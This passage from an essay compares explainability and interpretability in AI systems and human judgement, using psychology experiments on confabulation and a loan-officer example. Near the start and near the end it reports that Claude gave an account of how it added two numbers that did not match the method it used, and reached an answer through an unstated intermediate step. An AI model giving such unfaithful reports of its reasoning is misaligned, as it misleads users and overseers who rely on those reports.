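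One result may help explain why the addition report was wrong. When the researchers swapped number words in the J-space, the model's answers changed much less reliably than when they swapped countries. They suggest that the model may handle small whole numbers outside the J-space, although the lens may just read numbers badly. If the first explanation is right, the model has little to report about the steps of a sum, so it gives a textbook explanation instead.

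### Placements under the four classifications

The "neither" entry in the table is Gambhir and colleagues' conclusion. The other entries come from applying each classification's definitions to the evidence above.

| System | Gambhir and colleagues | Atakishiyev and colleagues | NIST | Erasmus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary language model | Neither, for outsiders; partly interpretable for its developer | Hard to read; explainable, because it gives reasons on request | Hard to explain; interpretable if users can tell what an answer means for them | Explainable, but only the developer has the explanation; hard to interpret |
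| Open-weight language model | Barely interpretable; explainable only where someone has traced a behaviour and linked it to established knowledge | The same as a proprietary one | Somewhat easier to explain, because anyone can study the mechanism | Explainable; hard to interpret as a whole |
| AlphaFold | Listed under "neither"; better placed at low interpretability and medium explainability | Low on both without an added explanation module | Hard to explain; interpretable to a biologist who can use the predicted shape | Explainable; hard to interpret |
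| Number generator with public code | Barely interpretable if the test is approximation, highly if it is description length | Easy to read; gives no reasons | Easy to explain; an output means only "an unpredictable number" | Explainable; trivially interpretable |

Language models have moved the most on the how-question since 2024. Anthropic had already reported locating millions of concepts inside an earlier model, Claude Sonnet, while noting that people mostly treat such models as black boxes. Locating a concept doesn't show what the model does with it. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers connected concepts into procedures and changed the model's answers by editing them. This justifies moving the models up from "barely interpretable" for the behaviours that researchers have traced, but that label still fits the rest of their behaviour.

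Language models have moved less on the physicists' explainability axis, and the evidence for that movement is cases like the preeclampsia prompt. They haven't moved on the scale that Atakishiyev and colleagues use, because they could already give reasons and answer follow-up questions. Researchers can now sometimes check those reasons against the mechanism, and a model's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 failed that check.

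## Where human intuition and judgement fall

When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described a correct method that it hadn't used. People can make the same mistake about their own judgements, and psychologists have studied this since at least the 1970s. Their experiments are relevant to the loan officer from the first section, who refused our applicant because of "a feeling" and may not know whether the missed payment was the real reason.

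### Steps and feelings

Parts of the officer's judgement may be easy to follow. Suppose he works out on paper that the repayments would take 40% of the applicant's income, and the bank's limit is 35%. Anyone can check the division and the comparison. Because this reasoning is deliberate, he can put every step in the file, whereas with intuition he has only the verdict to record.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, combines something like both. It searches through possible moves and replies, and it uses a neural network to score how promising the resulting positions are. You can write out the search as a series of boards. The network learned to score positions from a huge number of games, and nobody can say how particular games led to a particular score. The search also depends on the network, because each line of play has to stop somewhere and the position at that point needs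 a score. The officer's calculation may likewise depend on a hunch, for instance that the applicant will keep her job.

A programmer could make AlphaGo display a few lines of play that agree with the network's score. You could follow every move and be convinced without learning why the network gave the position that score. People may do something similar when they reach a conclusion by intuition and then think of an argument for it. The chess player who moved their queen and described a plan may have been doing this.

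You can test whether a reason affected a decision by removing it and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose a colleague shows the officer that the missed payment was the bank's error. If he now approves the loan, the missed payment mattered. If he still wants to refuse, something else was enough for a refusal. The missed payment may still have played a part, because he could have had two reasons that were each sufficient, like the two switches under the OR rule.

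Pressing people for reasons can also make their judgement worse. A Go master who played only the moves he could justify to a beginner would play badly. A loan officer who has to justify every feeling may offer a weak argument for a sound judgement, then abandon the judgement when a colleague refutes the argument. He could instead say that he can't explain the feeling but that it comes from reading several thousand files, and report how often such feelings have been right. This would help the bank decide how much weight to give his judgement, though it wouldn't tell the applicant why he refused her.

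Researchers may be able to describe an intuition even when the person who has it can't. *The limits of explainability*, Ito's essay for Wired, describes a hypothesis from Josh Tenenbaum's group at MIT that the brain has an "intuitive physics engine". This engine would make rough, probabilistic predictions from noisy information, letting a person see at a glance whether a stack of blocks is about to fall. If the hypothesis is right, it partly explains how people make this judgement, even if they can say only that the stack looked unsteady.

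Ito also suggests that some intuitive computations may not be explainable at all, and gives the example of an expert skier who can't explain what she does. But the example shows only that she can't explain it herself. Someone who filmed her and measured the forces on her skis might still learn a good deal about how she does it.

### Three candidate positions

People give reasons for their decisions, but nobody can determine a decision by inspecting a brain. That suggests intuition is explainable but not interpretable, which would put it in the quadrant that Gambhir and colleagues leave empty. Atakishiyev and colleagues would have to accept this placement, since they define explainability as requiring only reasons.

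If people often invent their reasons, intuition may fit better under "neither". Gambhir's joke that the human mind is the most uninterpretable neural network of all is consistent with this, though he doesn't discuss the reasons people give.

It's also possible that different kinds of human judgement belong in different places on the two axes. A sum on paper, a preference for one face over another and an expert's diagnosis may differ from each other as much as the lending formula differs from a deep network. To choose among these options, we need to know when people's accounts of their own judgements are accurate.

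### Stockings, detergent and a power saw

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier research on this and added several small experiments. In the best known, 52 passers-by took part in what looked like a consumer survey. They examined four pairs of nylon stockings, chose the pair they thought was the best quality, and said why. All four pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

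In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then did a word-association task. Some of the pairs were meant to steer their answers. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

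People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Readers of both versions found the passage about equally moving, but 86% of those who had read about the crib said it had increased the impact. In another study, the noise of a power saw in the hall didn't lower people's ratings of a film, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

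Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by looking for a plausible cause, using general ideas about what causes what, rather than by observing the process behind them. These explanations are accurate when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

On this theory, the loan officer could be right about the missed payment without any special knowledge of his own mind. A missed payment is noticeable and a plausible reason to refuse a loan. If it caused the refusal, he will say so, but so would another banker who had only seen the file. If he actually refused because the applicant's file was the last one before lunch, he will probably still name the missed payment.

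Nisbett and Wilson admit several weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong (though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports). Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. The factors that had an effect may have been only one cause among several, so a participant who named a different one may have named a more important cause. The experiments also don't show that people could never report their reasoning accurately, because the participants had no training in introspection, weren't told to watch their own thinking, and answered questions seconds or minutes after the decision.

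### Reasons for a choice that people didn't make

The stocking study shows a pattern across a group, but it can't show that any particular shopper gave a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect false reasons given by individuals. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

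Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even counting everything they said afterwards, including in a final interview, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Some participants had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time detected slightly more swaps, but how alike the two faces looked made no difference.

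Most people then explained the choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that can't have led to their original choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said they liked the dark hair of the woman in the photograph they were now holding. Others gave reasons that must have come from the original choice, such as saying they had chosen a woman because she smiled, although the woman in the photograph they now held was solemn. Many answers were too general to assign to either face.

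Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no differences between explanations of real and swapped choices. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, on which people normally confabulate and anyone who claims a report is truthful has to argue for it.

That reading goes further than the data. The result shows that you can't identify a confabulated reason by how it sounds, so the loan officer's confidence gives our applicant little evidence that his stated reason is the real one, but it doesn't show that the reason is false. Choosing between two strangers' faces has no consequences and no right answer, and people may remember such choices poorly. An officer who had refused one applicant and approved another might well notice if someone swapped their files. The experiment shows that people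 can sincerely give false reasons, but not how often loan officers do.

### Did the shoppers know after all?

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review from 2014, argue that psychologists have accepted weak evidence because it fits their intuitions about intuition. They distinguish five things that a person might be unaware of when making a decision. Here they are with examples from the bank:

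| What the person may be unaware of | The loan officer |
|---|---|
| The outcome that the decision is about | An earlier borrower's default influences him, though he never consciously took it in |
| The link between a cue and the outcome | He sees the missed payment but doesn't know that it predicts default |
| The cue itself | He doesn't notice that her file was the last in the pile |
| How he uses the cues | He notices her income and her missed payment, but not that he counts the payment only when income is low |
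| Having made a decision | He thinks he is still reading the file, but he has already decided |

The how-question mostly concerns the fourth row. An officer could know every fact that influenced him and still be wrong about how he combined them.

Newell and Shanks also list four requirements for a good test of awareness. Irrelevant pressures such as embarrassment shouldn't affect the answers, and the questions should concern information relevant to the decision. Researchers should ask them during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards, and give people the same cues they had when they decided.

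Newell and Shanks say the stocking study fails the second requirement, an objection that goes back to Smith and Miller in 1978. Shoppers tended to examine the stockings one at a time from left to right. A shopper might use the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one". Each pair is no worse than the one before, so she ends up preferring the right-most pair without having considered its position. If she says she chose by quality, she is describing her rule correctly. Newell and Shanks compare her with someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where nobody would say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced the choice.

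This is a good objection, but the rule can't explain every choice. Anyone who applied it strictly to four identical pairs would always choose the last, but some people chose the first. The shopper is also wrong about the stockings, even if she is right about her method, because the pair she chose was no better than the others. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask people whether they had compared the pairs one after another, which Nisbett and Wilson didn't do.

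*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that sceptics about introspection confuse the psychological causes of a decision-making process with the process itself, and then blame introspection for errors about the causes. The officer may know that he compared her income with the repayments and then thought about the missed payment, even if he doesn't know what drew his attention to it.

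Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers did. These results count against the claim that the officer knows no more about his decision than another banker would. Overall, they find little convincing evidence of unconscious influences in the areas of decision making they review.

Other psychologists replied that the review went too far. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that research hasn't established an "intelligent" unconscious with a significant role in decisions, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but think the review understates the evidence. They add that the architecture of the mind makes it likely that people sometimes can't report their own thinking.

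Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with the swapped photographs but tried to improve people's reports. For some choices, an expert guided participants in describing how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of their decision processes but can access them through specific mental acts.

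The guidance clearly made a large difference to detection. However, people can notice a swap by remembering which face they picked, even if they don't know why they picked it. Describing a choice carefully would help them remember it even if some of the description were wrong. So the result is strong evidence that people can keep a better record of their choices, but weaker evidence that they can find the true causes. A bank could apply this by asking the officer to describe what he was paying attention to as soon as he made his decision, before anyone questioned it.

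### An intuition turned into a rule

Day-old male and female chicks look almost identical, but egg producers want to remove the males before paying to feed them. Professional chick sexers tell them apart by looking for about half a second at a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent. They can sort around a thousand chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. The five professionals interviewed for *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) said they took two to six years to reach their best performance.

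Biederman and Shiffrar watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in 18 pictures. Comparing the circled areas, they saw a simple difference in the genital bump, which was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They wrote a one-page instruction sheet with sketches, explaining where to look and that male genitals look round, like a ball or a watermelon, while female ones look pointed or flat.

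Students and academics who knew nothing about chicks classified 60.5% of the 18 pictures correctly before reading the sheet, when guessing would give 50%. After about a minute with the sheet, they classified 84% correctly. Other novices took the test twice without instruction and did slightly worse the second time. The five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures.

The novices also started making the professionals' mistakes. Before the instruction, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture was 0.21. Afterwards it was 0.82, higher than the correlation of 0.57 between two halves of the professional group.

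Biederman and Shiffrar doubt that their novices, after a minute's reading, could match professionals in a hatchery. The pictures came from a set meant to show rare and difficult types. Professionals never misclassified the most common types, and with a live bird they can change the pressure of their fingers to see the shape better. Biederman and Shiffrar also think professionals recognize some rare birds by remembering specific types, since the simple rule doesn't work when the shape isn't clear. Learning these types took most of the later years of training.

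The experiment still shows that a simple rule can account for much of an expert's intuition. None of the professionals remembered seeing simple diagrams like the ones on the sheet. They had learned by sexing live birds and having experts check the results. They could partly describe what they did. Some called males "round" and females "pointy", and Carlson agreed with the researchers' sketch when he saw it. But they had no short statement of where to look and what to look for.

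The instruction sheet acts as a surrogate for the expert. It reproduces many of his outputs, including his errors, which is a harder test than agreement on easy cases. But like the bank's surrogate tree, it could match the outputs without describing the process that produced them. The professionals said they were looking at the bump and also "matching types", so a fast expert might recognize a whole pattern that correlates with convexity.

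A bank could study its loan officer in the same way. It could give him a few hundred invented files that differ in income, missed payments and years in work, and fit a simple formula or decision tree to his verdicts. If this model also predicted his verdicts on new files, the bank would have a rough answer to the how-question without relying on his own account of how he decides. It could then compare the weight he says he gives to a missed payment with its weight in the model. It would still have to watch for influences that weren't in the files, such as an applicant's accent.

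### Whether a feeling deserves trust

A chick sexer's employer had very good reason to trust the sexer, whether or not the sexer could state the rule on Biederman and Shiffrar's sheet. Experts settled disagreements by cutting the bird open to examine its sex organs. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers 1 cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 35/36 of the time, or about 97.2%, to earn anything.

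The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in a 2009 paper on when to trust it. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those regularities, with good feedback. Neither condition requires the expert to explain the judgement, and the expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the judgement is sound.

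An intuition can also be easy to explain but wrong. Ito cites a puzzle from Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, presumably because $1.10 minus $1 is 10 cents. The ball actually costs 5 cents, because if it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

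Chick sexing meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Lending probably meets the first to some extent, since missed payments seem to predict default. But the loan officer gets only slow feedback on whether the people he lent to repaid, and he never learns whether the people he refused would have.

Suppose a loan officer with twenty years of experience sees 1,000 applicants, lends to 700 and refuses 300. Of the 700 borrowers, 35 default, a rate of 5%. If 150 of the 300 he refused would have defaulted, he was right to be wary of them. If only 15 would have, their rate is also 5%, and his intuition did no better than choosing at random. His record covers only the people he lent to, so it is the same in both cases and cannot show whether experience has made him good at lending or only confident.

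A bank could test a loan officer's intuition by lending to a random sample of the people he wanted to refuse and seeing how many repaid. This would cost some money, but the bank would learn whether to trust his intuition even if nobody ever managed to explain it.

### The officer's judgements on the chart

These findings favour the third candidate, which classifies different judgements differently. Judgements vary in how well anyone can answer the how-question about them and in how accurate the person's own reasons are.

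| Judgement | Does anyone know how the person reached it? | Do the person's reasons match the process? | Link to established knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer applies the lending formula on paper | Yes, unless he decided first and did the sums afterwards | Yes, on the same condition | As weak as the formula's |
| A shopper chooses one of four identical pairs of stockings | Perhaps, by comparing the pairs in order | Disputed | None, since no pair was better |
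| A participant explains a choice after the photographs have been swapped | No | Certainly not if the reason fits only the other face | None |
| A professional sexes a chick | Partly, thanks to the rule about shape | Partly, since sexers mentioned both the bump and the types | Strong, because the shape goes with the bird's sex |
| An officer refuses a loan because of a feeling | No, unless the bank studies his decisions | Unknown | Strong for missed payments, but perhaps irrelevant to this refusal |

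The four classifications disagree about the last row. Gambhir and colleagues wouldn't call the officer's hunch explainable just because he knows why missed payments matter. Someone would first have to show that the missed payment influenced his hunch. Atakishiyev and colleagues would put him at the top of their scale, even if he were confabulating.

In NIST's terms, his refusal is interpretable if the applicant can tell what it means for her, but hardly explainable, because he can't describe the mechanism behind it. Erasmus and colleagues could accept a complete description of what happened in his brain as an explanation, but nobody has one. His hunch is therefore harder to explain than the output of the bank's network, whose 50,000 weights are on file.

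### One standard or two

Since a bank will accept a loan officer's decision based on a feeling, it may seem unfair to demand a fuller explanation for a neural network's decision. The philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors argue against this double standard. They think people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and so ask too much of algorithms. People usually justify their actions by citing their beliefs and aims rather than their neurons, and Zerilli and his co-authors want algorithmic decisions to be explained at the same level.

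Sarkar (2022) notes in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that people can't observe each other's thoughts and know their own only partly. Nor is any explanation neutral, because the person giving it wants to achieve something. Everyday explanations still work, though. An employee who says she was late because her bus was cancelled has told her manager enough. When a mother asks her son why he ate his brother's dessert, he understands from the situation that she wants him to justify taking more than his share, not to tell her he was hungry.

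The loan applicant doesn't need a full account of the officer's brain or the network's weights. If "you missed a payment" is a good enough reason from the officer, it should be good enough from the network. But the reason is useful to her only if the missed payment really affected the decision, and that may not be true whether the reason comes from the officer or an explanation module. A single standard could therefore mean testing the reasons from both or accepting both untested, but accepting them untested leaves her no better informed.

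The bank might also defend its network by comparing it to physics. If you ask a particle physicist why she believes in the Higgs boson, she can either tell you a simple story that leaves out most of the evidence or recommend years of study, yet nobody calls physics a black box. Perhaps a credit model with hundreds of billions of parameters is similar, and its decisions have no short explanation.

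A good explanation need not be short. A physicist's explanation may take years of study to follow, but other physicists can do that study, check her statistics and disagree with her. No group of people has learned to follow a large credit model in this way. A loan officer's judgement falls somewhere between the two. He can train a younger colleague, as the chick sexers' teachers did, but he can't be sure what the colleague has learned from him.

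The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reply to the case for one standard by arguing that some situations justify asking more transparency of algorithms than of people. The bank example gives two reasons to take this seriously. A network may decide every application the bank receives, so one bad rule affects far more people than one officer's prejudice. The bank can also meet a higher standard for the network with reasonable effort, because it can run our applicant's file again with the missed payment removed and everything else the same. This test is less reliable with the officer because he will remember the first file.

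Sarkar sees less value in this kind of access, and concludes that understanding how models function may not make them much easier to explain than human behaviour. Even with complete knowledge of a model's parameters and activations, someone still has to summarize them at the right level to explain the model. The training data may also be missing or too large to inspect. Sarkar calculates that fifty people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to check the labels of ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures, at 30 seconds each.

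That may be true of a model that nobody has studied. But researchers can repeat a model's decision with one thing changed, which is a large advantage and doesn't require reading the weights. They used this to show that Claude reached its answer about the spider's legs through an intermediate step, "spider", that it didn't state. Johansson and colleagues had to use sleight of hand to learn much less about a person.

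Access to the training data wouldn't clearly favour either the officer or the network. The bank can't inspect everything that shaped the officer over twenty years. But if its records omit what would have happened to the applicants it refused, a network trained on those records, like the officer, learns only from the outcomes of applicants the bank accepted.

The philosopher Uwe Peters gives a different argument that people and algorithms aren't equally opaque. When people give a reason for a decision, they often adjust their later thoughts and actions to fit it. Suppose the officer tells our applicant that he refused her because of the missed payment. The next day, a friend of his manager applies with the same income and the same missed payment. The officer now has to refuse the friend too, find a difference between the two applicants, or admit that his reason wasn't the real one. So even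 a reason he made up may come to govern his later decisions. Computing a SHAP value has no such effect, because it doesn't change the network.

If Peters is right, the officer's reasons are more useful for predicting what he will do next than for explaining what he did. They wouldn't tell the first applicant what caused her refusal, but she could hold the bank to them. Machines may not differ completely from humans in this respect, because a language model with its earlier explanations in its context might also adjust its later answers to fit them.

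None of the experiments on stockings or faces tested whether people's later decisions follow the reasons they give. A bank could check this in its own records by comparing the officer's decisions before and after he first gave missed payments as a reason, to see whether he became more consistent in how he treated them.
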